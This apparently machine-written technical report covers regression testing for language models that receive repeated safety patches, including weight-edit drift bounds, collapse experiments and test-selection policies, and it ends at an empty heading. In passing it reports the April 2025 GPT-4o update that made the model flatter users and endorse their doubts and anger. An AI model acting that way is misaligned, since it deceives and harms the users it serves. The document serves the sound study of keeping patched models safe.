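# Regression testing for AI models that receive many successive safety edits

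## Safety edits, regressions and the choice of tests

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check whether it broke something that used to work. Software engineers have done it for decades. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now face the same task because they keep changing models that people already use. Many of these changes are safety edits, or patches, each meant to correct one unsafe behaviour, such as abusive language or a harmful reply to a user in distress. A patch can fix the behaviour it targets but also undo an earlier patch or damage an ability unrelated to safety.

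### Why developers repair released models

A new major version of a model takes a lot of computing, data and checking. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual pace at one or two major releases a year, so a customer may run a model with a known safety gap for months. Many gaps come to light only after release, and they tend to be narrow. For example, a model may write toxic text about one demographic group and behave normally on nearly everything else. According to *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a developer without a patching method can retrain the model from scratch, fine-tune it broadly and risk disrupting behaviour that was fine, or leave the defect in place.

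Commercial models change often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after launch, most of them about personality and helpfulness. GPT-5.2 Instant got a new system prompt on January 22, 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*) and another update on February 10 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same fault can also need repair more than once. OpenAI retrained its default model in October 2025 to respond better to users in distress, and in May 2026 it described another round of training on conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

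### The forms a repair takes

The most targeted repairs to a language model compute changes to some of its weights, the learned numbers it uses to produce output. Locate-then-edit methods, which researchers have used mostly to correct facts, find the weights that seem to hold a fact or behaviour and calculate a change to them. Hsu and colleagues adapt this approach to toxic output. Their system scans a generated sentence from the start until a toxicity score crosses a threshold, then removes nearby words one at a time to find the one most responsible. It tries other likely words in that place, sorts them into toxic and acceptable, and computes a small weight change that favours an acceptable word over the toxic ones. The model then generates the sentence again, and the system keeps the edit only if toxicity has not risen. *EVA* (2026) applies directly computed weight changes to jailbreaks,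 prompts that get a model to produce output its safety training was meant to prevent.

Such an edit targets a handful of prompts, but it can also change responses to others. One variant of the method that Hsu and colleagues built changes the model's last weight matrix, which turns the internal state into a score for every word fragment in the vocabulary. The model uses the edited matrix to compute every response. The method keeps the change small to protect other output, but only testing can show whether a given response has changed. The built-in check covers toxicity in the repaired sentence, so it would miss a regression in arithmetic, for example.

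An unlearning step also changes weights, to remove specified knowledge or data from the model, such as instructions for making a weapon. A request for such a removal is called an unlearning request. Some methods try to limit the side effects. CKU, described in *EVA*, updates only parameters that contribute little to the model's general abilities, but the altered weights are still used to produce every response.

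A further round of training is less precise. The developer shows the model ideal responses, or scores its responses and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. This can change the response to any prompt, including those that earlier training had taught the model to refuse. As Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) puts it, "There's no firewall protecting 'safety weights' from 'capability weights.'" The remark is about models that keep learning while in use, but it applies equally to a model that its developer retrains in separate steps.

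Other repairs leave the model's weights unchanged. One is a learned prefix, a short sequence of numerical vectors that the system places before every input. Arif and colleagues trained 50 such vectors to make a model respond like a safer one. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model, this added 0.003% to the number of parameters. Because the prefix precedes every input, it can alter every response, and successive prefix patches can interfere with one another, but deleting the prefix restores the old model exactly.

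A system prompt is text that the developer places before each conversation to instruct the model. Changing it is the quickest repair. When the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Because the system prompt is part of every conversation, a mistake in it can affect all of them. After the chatbot Grok produced extremist statements in July 2025, its developer xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

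An outside filter, by contrast, changes the response to only some prompts. It is a separate program that inspects messages and blocks or redirects the ones it flags. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, described a similar component, a router that can send a single sensitive message to a different model while the default model handles the rest. If a filter reads only prompts, the developer can run it alone over the prompts of every test in the suite, and the filter gives no reason to re-run tests in which it flags nothing.

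In practice, developers use different kinds of repair together. For the October 2025 update, OpenAI combined further training with rerouting of sensitive conversations and wider access to crisis hotlines (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Developers also make repairs one at a time, as faults surface. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the model produced by the previous edit, whereas in batch editing researchers compute all the edits together from the original model. Released models normally undergo sequential editing, which has been the harder case. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) starts from a substantial performance gap between the two and derives a method to close it.

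### What counts as a regression

A regression is a behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is worse after it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model before the October patch (August 15) with the model after it (October 3). On deliberately hard mental-health conversations, the share of responses within policy rose from 0.273 to 0.926. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, it rose from 0.507 to 0.976. Ten of the eleven other content categories also improved. The score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, fell from 0.46 to 0.44. OpenAI gives no error margins, and drops this small may be noise, but regression testing exists to find small losses like these in areas the patch did not target.

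Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, define a software test as an identifier, an input and the output that the specification requires. A test reveals a fault if the program's output is wrong. The counterpart for a language model is an evaluation, a set of prompts with a scoring rule that measures one capability or safety property. The scoring rule can be misleading, as Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, where some models scored as safe after an edit because they had stopped producing sentences. For example, an edited model asked how to hack a cash machine might just repeat the word "Car", and a safety classifier would label the response safe.

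An average score can also hide regressions. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and after a patch it gets 84. It may have gained ten and lost six. Each of the six is a negative flip, an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *CASPER* (2026) identifies the main difference from ordinary software as the fact that a new model version can be more accurate overall and still fail cases it used to handle, whereas one failed regression test in ordinary software already signals a fault. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) considers companies that build products on someone else's model, which the provider may update without notice. In an exploratory comparison of several model versions, tests aimed at particular risks found losses that overall metrics had missed.

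Over a long series of safety edits, small losses can add up unnoticed. *Formalizing Regression Testing for Agile and Continuous Integration Environments* (Das and Gary, 2025) treats development as a chain of versions in which each serves as the reference for the next. This is enough for a program with exact outputs, since an output that stays identical at every step is identical in the first and last versions. Model scores vary between runs, so a developer has to tolerate small drops at each step. A model that loses half a point at each of 20 patches loses ten points in total, even if no single comparison looked alarming. To catch such losses, the developer needs to compare all later versions against a fixed baseline, which is one chosen earlier version.

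### Five ways to choose tests

In a constructed example, a company runs a chat model and applies 20 patches to it in one year, in a mixture of the forms above. That is well above the five major updates that OpenAI counted for GPT-4o, but it includes small changes to prompts and filters. The company's test suite holds 60 evaluations. Half measure safety properties, such as refusing to help with weapons, and half measure capabilities, such as arithmetic or writing code. The suite stays at 60 for simplicity, although real suites grow with the repairs. After the October patch, for example, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests.

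The simplest policy is retest-all, which means running the whole suite after every change. Here that comes to 60 × 20 = 1,200 evaluation runs in the year. Das and Gary express the obstacle as a time window. If *c*(*t*) is the time needed to set up and run test *t*, and Δτ is the time available before testing must end, then a chosen set of tests is feasible only if

Σ *c*(*t*) ≤ Δτ,

with the sum running over the chosen tests. Retest-all is the case in which the window is long enough for everything. One way to get there is to keep the suite small. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of high-value cases, drawn from core workflows and past failures, which runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change.

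*An Empirical Study of Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Graves, Harrold and colleagues, 2001) describes safe selection as a way to run fewer tests with a guarantee that, under stated conditions, the chosen subset contains every test in the suite that can reveal a fault in the changed program. ("Safe" here does not refer to AI safety.) In software, the guarantee depends on tracing which code each test executes. If an engineer rewrites one function, a test that never executes that function should give the same result as before. The company could reason in much the same way about a filter that acts on flagged prompts. But a weight edit changes numbers that are used to compute every response, so it is hard to see which of the 60 evaluations safe selection would let the company skip.

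Minimization keeps only the smallest subset of tests that still covers every changed part. If three evaluations all cover refusals of weapons requests, it keeps one, but the two it drops may contain the prompt that now fails. Rothermel and Harrold raise this concern about suites that test what a program does, rather than suites designed to exercise each piece of code. Language model evaluations also test what the model does.

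With random selection, the company runs a fixed number of evaluations chosen at random, say 15 of the 60. If a patch has damaged the behaviour behind just one evaluation, the chance of selecting that evaluation is 25%. If it has damaged the behaviour behind four, the chance of selecting at least one of them is about 69%. Random selection therefore detects widespread damage fairly well but often misses narrow damage. It is a natural baseline for more sophisticated methods because it requires no theory about what the patch might have affected.

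Ordering, or prioritization, drops no evaluations in advance. The company runs the 60 evaluations in order, starting with those most likely to fail, and stops when time runs out or when it has seen enough to reject the patch. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) describes the aim as finding as many faults as possible as early as possible. How well this works depends on how well the ranking predicts failure.

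Researchers compare test selection methods by cost and by fault detection. Graves and colleagues define a method's cost as *A* + *E*(*T*′), where *A* is the cost of choosing the tests and *E*(*T*′) is the cost of running the chosen set *T*′ and checking the results. The method is worthwhile only if this total is below *E*(*T*), the cost of running and checking the full suite. For a language model, checking can be the expensive part. For example, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI's work on distress. Fault detection measures how well the chosen tests expose faults that the full suite would expose. Graves and colleagues count a selection as a success if it keeps at least one fault-revealing test whenever the full suite has one. By that measure, a selection that detects a loss of arithmetic ability but misses a broken refusal scores as well as one that detects both.

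Coverage is the share of a program's parts, or of a model's listed behaviours, that a test suite exercises. It limits every method of test selection, because a method can only choose tests that are already in the suite. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so no selection from its existing evaluations could have included one.

### Two questions about the example

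The company needs to know how damage accumulates over its 20 patches. The damage may stay limited to individual skills, or it may end in collapse, where the model loses its general ability to produce usable text. The company also needs to know which of the 60 evaluations to run after each patch. Testing only the newest patch is not enough, because each patch could undo any earlier one, and 20 patches form 190 such pairs.

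No study found so far takes a model through a long series of safety edits and compares policies for re-testing it along the way, so any advice about the 60 evaluations is inferred from related evidence. Mathematical analysis and experiments on edited models provide evidence about how damage accumulates. Most of the evidence on choosing tests comes from experiments and company records on ordinary software. Statistical methods help to tell a real drop from noise, and reports on deployed models show which failures developers missed. *Test Before You Deploy* lists building test suites systematically and setting reliable pass marks among the open problems.

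## Mathematical analysis of how weight edits accumulate

The easiest of the company's 20 patches to analyse are those that change weights by a formula. The formula gives the exact change at each step, so researchers can add up the changes to work out how far the weights may drift. Their analysis covers locate-then-edit methods, which Hsu and colleagues adapted from correcting facts to correcting toxic output.

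### One edit, step by step

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network with two weight matrices, which are grids of numbers. Locate-then-edit methods treat the second matrix, *W*, as a store of associations. The earlier part of the network turns the text into a list of numbers, the key *k*. Multiplying the key by *W* gives another list, the value *Wk*, which later layers turn into an answer. In "The president of the United States is", the key comes from the word "States", the last word of the subject.

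To change the answer, the editor runs the prompt and records *k*. It then searches for a value *v* that makes the new answer most likely. The residual, *r* = *v* − *Wk*, is the difference between *v* and the current value. Finally, the editor computes a change Δ to the matrix that eliminates the residual while disturbing other associations as little as possible.

For this last step, researchers collect a large set of keys *K*₀ from ordinary text, such as Wikipedia, along with the values *V*₀ that the matrix already produces for them. The editor chooses the Δ that minimizes

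‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *v*‖² + λ‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₀ − *V*₀‖².

The first term measures the error on the new association and the second the disturbance to old ones. The number λ sets the balance between them. MEMIT, a widely used editor, sets it to 15,000. The solution is

Δ = *r* *k*ᵀ(*k* *k*ᵀ + *P*)⁻¹, where *P* = λ*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ.

If every quantity is a single number, the weight change is *rk*/(*k*² + *P*). With *k*, *r* and *P* all equal to 1, the weight moves by 0.5, half of the change needed to make the edit in full. Increasing the old-knowledge term *P* makes the weight change smaller.

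In a full matrix, the resistance to an edit differs by direction. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an edit with key *k* achieves a share *q*/(1 + *q*) of its residual, where *q* = *k*ᵀ*P*⁻¹*k*. This share is large when ordinary text makes little use of the key's direction. Among 10,000 factual edits on two models, those with a low *q* tended to fail and did little harm to related facts, while those with a high *q* tended to succeed but did more harm. Successful edits therefore need testing for side effects as much as doubtful ones do.

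Side effects arise because the model multiplies every key by the edited matrix. In the one-number case, the edit unintentionally shifts the value for a prompt with a key of 0.2 by 0.1. The editor AlphaEdit is designed to prevent such shifts by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys do not use. But the old keys use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats the weakly used ones as free. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured the resulting disturbance to old associations over 2,000 edits on LLaMA3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The disturbance kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

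### Three rules for adding the next edit

Sequential editing needs a rule for combining each new edit with the earlier ones. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* compares three such rules. Let Δₜ be the total change to the matrix after *t* edits.

The history-agnostic rule applies the formula as if each edit were the first:

Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ(*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ + *P*)⁻¹.

The history-regularized rule adds the keys of all earlier edits to the resistance, so that a new edit disturbs them less. It replaces the matrix in brackets with *A*ₜ = *k*₁*k*₁ᵀ + … + *k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ + *P*:

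Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ*A*ₜ⁻¹.

The batch-equivalent rule also subtracts whatever earlier edits already contribute to the new key:

Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (*r*ₜ − Δₜ₋₁*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ*A*ₜ⁻¹.

Here the editor measures each residual against the original weights, and the result is exactly what batch editing would give for the same edits. The batch solution is Δₜ = *B*ₜ*A*ₜ⁻¹, where *B*ₜ = *r*₁*k*₁ᵀ + … + *r*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ. Before the new edit, *B*ₜ₋₁ = Δₜ₋₁*A*ₜ₋₁, which equals Δₜ₋₁(*A*ₜ − *k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ). Adding *r*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ gives *B*ₜ = Δₜ₋₁*A*ₜ + (*r*ₜ − Δₜ₋₁*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ, and multiplying by *A*ₜ⁻¹ gives the rule. The editor needs only the original weights and two running totals, however many edits it has made.

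The difference is easy to see in a layer with a single weight. Suppose that every key is 1, the old-knowledge term is 1 and every residual stays at 1. Under each rule, the first edit moves the weight by 1/2. For the second edit, the history-agnostic rule adds another 1/2 and the history-regularized rule adds 1/3. The batch-equivalent rule accounts for the half of the correction that the weight already supplies, so it adds only a third of the remaining half, or 1/6.

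| Edits | History-agnostic | History-regularized | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 2.65 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.49 | 0.999 |

Holding the residuals at 1 is a worst case, because every edit then requires the full correction again. If the target instead stays fixed and the editor measures the remaining gap after each edit, the history-agnostic rule moves the weight by a total of 0.999 over ten edits, compared with 5.0 in the worst case. The history-regularized rule moves it by 0.91, the same as batch editing. This match with batch editing is a special case of an identity in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), which also holds for full matrices.

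At the other extreme, where the keys do not overlap, the three rules give the same result. If this carries over to safety edits, the choice of rule matters most for patches on the same topic, such as several fixes to how a model responds in conversations about self-harm. Some overlap becomes likely in a long series of edits.

### The growth bounds and their assumptions

For real matrices, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves upper bounds on the size of the weights after *t* edits. It measures size by the Frobenius norm, ‖*W*‖, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Let κ be the greatest length of any key, ρ the greatest length of any residual, and *p* the weakest resistance of the old-knowledge term in any direction. The number α measures how well the keys cover all directions. The bounds are:

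- History-agnostic: ‖*W*ₜ‖ ≤ ‖*W*₀‖ + ρ*t*/(2√*p*)
- History-regularized: ‖*W*ₜ‖ ≤ ‖*W*₀‖ + (ρκ/α)(1 + ln *t*)
- Batch-equivalent: ‖*W*ₜ‖ ≤ ‖*W*₀‖ + ρκ/α

The linear bound arises because each history-agnostic edit can move the weights by up to the same amount. Under the history-regularized rule, the resistance grows with the number of edits, so edit number *s* can add at most a constant divided by *s*. These limits add up in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like a logarithm. In the batch solution, the combined demand of the edits and the resistance grow at the same rate, so the bound is constant. The paper uses the one-number case to show that the weights can grow at these rates.

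One of the proof's two assumptions is that the keys and residuals never exceed a fixed length. This is reasonable for a working model, but the model itself produces both, and they can grow as its weights grow. According to the paper, this is why weights can explode shortly before collapse without contradicting the bounds. The theory therefore describes drift in a working model better than it describes collapse.

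The other assumption is that the keys of the edits cover every direction. The proofs of the logarithmic and constant bounds rely on this, but *t* edits can cover at most *t* directions. The keys in LLaMA3-8B have 14,336 entries, so even 10,000 edits are too few, and the bounds give no usable number for 20 patches. The constant bound does not rise with further edits, but it can be very high. Since α cannot exceed κ² divided by the number of directions, ρκ/α is at least 14,336 times ρ/κ in this model.

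*BetaEdit* proves that, even for a short series of edits, the history-regularized rule leaves a smaller total change than the history-agnostic one, provided that no two edits push the weights in opposing directions. (The totals are equal if the edits do not overlap at all.) Safety edits could violate the theorem's condition, for example if one patch makes a model refuse more requests and a later patch corrects excessive refusals.

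The same paper also reports two attempts to limit drift without using the edit history. One doubled λ to 30,000, and the other replaced the keys of past edits with random ones. Both reduced drift somewhat, but the edits worked less well. A developer who wants less drift and effective edits therefore needs a record of the keys that earlier patches changed.

### Tests with up to 10,000 edits

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* tests the rules on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Each model received up to 10,000 edits, one at a time. Many of the edits came from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. One edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The success score measures how often the model gives the new answer, and the generality score measures how often it does so when the prompt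 is reworded. The locality score measures whether the model still answers neighbouring prompts correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is".

On LLaMA3, MEMIT with the history-agnostic rule and AlphaEdit with the history-regularized rule both failed after about 2,000 edits. Their success rates fell sharply, as did the model's accuracy on SST, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Batch editing still worked after 10,000 edits. With the history-regularized rule, MEMIT lasted until around 6,000 edits, when its weights grew abruptly and its scores dropped. Across the experiments, the order in which the rules failed matched the order of the bounds. Trimming each update after computing it, as PRUNE and similar methods do, delayed failure by only a few hundred edits.

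Weight growth and failure occurred together, but this does not prove that one caused the other. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) intervened more directly by setting some columns of the update to zero. As the update shrank, the model's internal representations of other tasks moved back towards those of the unedited model. This supports a causal link, although shrinking the update also removes part of the edit.

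The batch-equivalent rule held up much better on CounterFact, using MEMIT's objective on Qwen3-8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Success on edited prompts (%) | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| Success on reworded prompts (%) | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Locality (%) | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| SST (%) | 83.0 | 81.5 |
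| Weight norm, layer 4 | 170 | 212 |

The model did not collapse, but it did regress. After 10,000 edits it gave the wrong answer to about 9% of the edited prompts, even though the rule finds the best available compromise between all the edits. The norm of layer 4 was also still rising, though the increase per thousand edits had slowed from 7 to 3.

Rounding errors also build up in the fastest version of the method, which updates its results from one edit to the next. After 10,000 edits, its success rate was 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for true batch editing. A slower version recomputes the total change from the original weights at each edit, and its scores matched those of batch editing exactly. A developer who plans many weight edits should therefore keep the original weights.

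Sequential editing is exactly equivalent to batch editing when each layer has its own independent objective, as in these tests. The equivalence no longer holds in the usual form of MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, because a change to one layer alters the keys that reach the next. The effect on success rates seems modest. On CounterFact, two versions of the sequential method reached 89.7% and 93.8%, against 92.1% for batch editing.

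### Local damage behind steady benchmarks

The MMLU score of the edited Qwen3-8B fell by two points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, which may be noise. In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues scored MMLU on 200 questions, and a score near 72% on that many questions has a standard error of about three points. Locality fell from 11.3 to 8.8, so the model lost about 22% of the correct neighbouring answers it still had after 1,000 edits.

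The starting figure is low mostly because an answer counts as correct only if it is the model's single most likely output. Unedited models also score low, with 10.6 for GPT2-XL and between 21 and 22 for LLaMA3-8B. The paper gives no unedited score for Qwen3-8B, but the closest comparison, the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scores 14.0 in *BetaEdit*. If Qwen3-8B started near the same level, it lost about a fifth of its correct neighbouring answers in the first 1,000 edits and more than a third by 10,000.

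The comparison is firmer for LLaMA3-8B, because Liu and colleagues measured it before and after editing. They applied 5,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, with their own method, GEDIT, which protects the directions that ordinary text uses most. Strict locality fell from 21.6 to 15.0. Under a looser rule, which counts a neighbouring prompt as correct if the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, locality fell from 89.6 to 66.5. Accuracy on SST, a sentiment test, fell from 96.5% to 94.0%, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen almost none of this damage.

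The scoring rule also affects how soon the damage shows. After 2,000 edits with GEDIT, strict locality fell only from 21.3 to 20.6, while the looser score fell from 89.3 to 78.1. The model's preference for the true answers was weakening before its top answers changed. Bingqing Liu is the first author of all three papers behind these locality figures, so the figures are not independent. However, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) also reports a large drop for LLaMA3-8B on the looser measure, from 89.5 before editing to about 68 after.

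This suggests the company should test general ability as well as prompts similar to those each patch targets. For a patch against weapons requests, these prompts would include harmless chemistry questions.

Storing edits outside the weights protects neighbouring prompts better, but the edits often fail on reworded prompts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* tests GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory and uses them when a matching key appears. After 10,000 edits on LLaMA3, GRACE gave the new answer to every edited prompt and scored 21.6 on locality, about the same as the unedited model. But it succeeded on only 13.8% of reworded prompts, compared with 71.4% for the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit. A safety patch with the same weakness would often fail when a user rephrased the request.

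### Weight size and other kinds of patch

The bounds limit how large the weights can become, but the harm also depends on the direction of the change. Liu and colleagues tracked how much each method disturbed the values of old keys. At some stages, GEDIT caused a larger total disturbance than a history-regularized version of MEMIT but kept better locality, which they attribute to GEDIT's protection of the most heavily used directions. Two patches that change the weights by the same amount can therefore do different harm, and the company cannot predict from the norm whether arithmetic or refusals will degrade.

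Weight size is an even poorer guide to the effects of further training. Xu and colleagues found that a long series of edits to GPT2-XL raised the L1 norm of the edited layer (the sum of the absolute values of its weights) by 61% with MEMIT and by 317% with ROME, an older editor. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the norm of the layers they checked by at most 0.27%. Fine-tuning can still change a model's behaviour considerably, so a developer who watched only the norm could miss a regression from a new round of safety training.

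The three bounds do not apply to such training, because it does not use the locate-then-edit formula. Learned prefixes, system prompts and filters leave the weights alone, so their side effects cannot show up in the norm. Many unlearning methods also change weights by training, and only experiments can show how one unlearning step affects the next. The theory may not cover even the patches that use the formula, because it was derived for facts tied to a named subject, such as a person's mother tongue. A behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests has no single subject from which to take a key.

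## Experiments with long sequences of factual edits

The growth bounds describe how far weights may drift, but they give little information about how a model behaves before it collapses. Researchers have observed this behavior by applying hundreds or thousands of factual edits to open models and testing them along the way. In the first such experiments, published in 2024, some models failed within 60 edits. Newer methods can keep a model working for thousands of edits, although a method that works on one model may still ruin another.

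### Gradual decline and sudden failure

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They drew four random samples of 1,000 edits from CounterFact and applied each sample one edit at a time. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit was meant to overwrite another. About every ten edits, they checked whether the model still gave the new answers from earlier edits. They also scored it on four language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

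With ROME, which changes a single layer, almost every new edit succeeded until a breaking point somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits. A developer who checked only the newest edit would have seen nothing wrong before then. But the neighbourhood score (the looser measure of locality) fell steadily from early on, and the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at the language tasks. At the breaking point, a single edit caused the model to lose nearly all the earlier edits, fail the language tasks and stop accepting new edits.

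Gupta and colleagues called this a disabling edit. To find out whether the damage had built up over the series, they applied the same edit to a fresh copy of the model, which also broke. The sudden failure therefore came from that edit rather than the hundreds before it. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit did.

MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, lasted longer, with sudden failure on GPT-J beginning after about 1,400 edits. This time, the edit that seemed to break the model did not do the same harm to a fresh copy, so the earlier edits must have contributed. A developer can recover from a disabling edit by rejecting it, but if the damage has accumulated, undoing the last edit probably leaves a model that is already close to failure.

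### A coding error behind the disabling edits

Two months later, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the disabling edits to ROME's software. For an edit with key *k* and residual *r*, ROME's formula gives the weight change

Δ = *r* *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*),

where *C* summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. To make an edit work in different contexts, ROME averages the key over several versions of the prompt, each with a random phrase in front. The code used this averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key of the bare prompt in others.

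Such a mix-up can cause very large changes because the formula's denominator, which is always positive when the same key is used throughout, can come close to zero when two different keys are used. Suppose *C* is the identity matrix, the averaged key is (1, 0) and the bare key is (0.01, 1). Using the averaged key throughout gives a denominator of 1, while mixing the two keys gives 0.01, so the mixed version changes the weights 100 times as much for the same residual.

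With the corrected code, GPT-J went through 5,000 CounterFact edits in sequence without a sudden collapse.

| Measure after 5,000 edits (%) | Original code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the new answer on edited prompts | 62.4 | 97.9 |
| Prefers the new answer on reworded prompts | 59.1 | 96.2 |
| Prefers the true answer on neighbouring prompts | 52.1 | 59.5 |

The correction did not stop the gradual decline. When the researchers applied the same 5,000 edits separately, each to a fresh model, the corrected code scored 80.6% on neighbouring prompts. A random choice between the two answers would score 50%, so applying the edits in sequence removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers also acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines after many edits.

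A fault in the editing software can do more harm than the edits themselves, so a developer has reason to re-run tests when the software changes, even if the edits stay the same.

### Perplexity as a cheap alarm

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) also found, in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, that a single ROME edit could cause collapse. Running a set of benchmarks after every edit takes too long, so they proposed detecting collapse with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. As the model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each word fragment. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log of these probabilities. A value of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely fragments each time.

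The team made 23 edited versions of each of three models, with perplexities ranging from normal to about 50,000, and benchmarked them all. Scores fell as perplexity rose. A small sample of text was enough to measure perplexity, so they used 50 sentences for their largest search. In that search, they applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh model and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse.

ROME edits caused collapse in 77 cases on GPT2-XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama-2-7B. In most of the GPT2-XL and GPT-J cases, the subject was a common single word at the very start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the NATO". This fits the coding error, because a word that opens the bare prompt no longer comes first when a random phrase precedes it, so its keys with and without the phrase may differ greatly.

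Only about 0.4% of CounterFact's 21,919 edits disabled GPT-J, but a random series of 20 edits would have had a 7% chance of including at least one of them.

Perplexity detected failures that locality missed. One edit to GPT2-XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Locality was perfect, but perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275, and accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 71% to 55%. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left perplexity and PIQA accuracy almost unchanged. Locality for a single edit is measured on very few prompts, and the edit may not have damaged the model's answers to any of them.

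Yang and colleagues then collected the 107 distinct edits that had broken at least one model and applied them in sequence. They tested four editing methods on three models, and ten of the twelve combinations collapsed in under 60 edits. One exception was fine-tuning on GPT-J, although perplexity still rose from 50 to 269. The other was MEMIT on GPT2-XL, which finished with a perplexity of 73, but only 23 of the 107 edits had worked. An acceptable perplexity after a patch can therefore mean that the patch changed very little in the model.

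The team also applied 107 ordinary edits in sequence. The table shows some of the results for Llama-2-7B. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in Natural Questions, it answers factual questions.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | PIQA (%) | LAMBADA (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| ROME, ordinary edits | 38 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
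| MEMIT, ordinary edits | 100 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary edits | 2,170 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME, hard edits | 119 billion | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that both ROME and MEMIT preserve the model's capabilities on ordinary edits, but their own figures for MEMIT contradict this. The model lost 94% of its correct answers on Natural Questions, while its perplexity stayed far below the alarm level of 1,000. The perplexity had nearly tripled from the original 37, which a developer comparing the two values would have noticed. Perplexity is therefore more useful when compared with a fixed baseline than with a pass mark, but it does not show which ability has suffered.

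Newer models and methods have the same problem with locality. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tests five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits, three had fallen to roughly 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four choices. One was AlphaEdit on a Qwen model, and the others were MEMIT and an aggressive form of fine-tuning on a Mistral model. Every edit had succeeded and locality looked normal, so a developer who relied on these two measures would have approved all three models.

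The same study describes another kind of damage that accuracy does not show. The researchers gave edited models passages that conflicted with what the models had learned, and measured how well their responses distinguished good evidence from bad. The measure fell to about 0.6 after editing but stayed at 1.0 after random weight changes of matched size. An edited model could therefore pass a test of factual recall and still handle a misleading document worse than before.

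### Acceleration and the effect of model size

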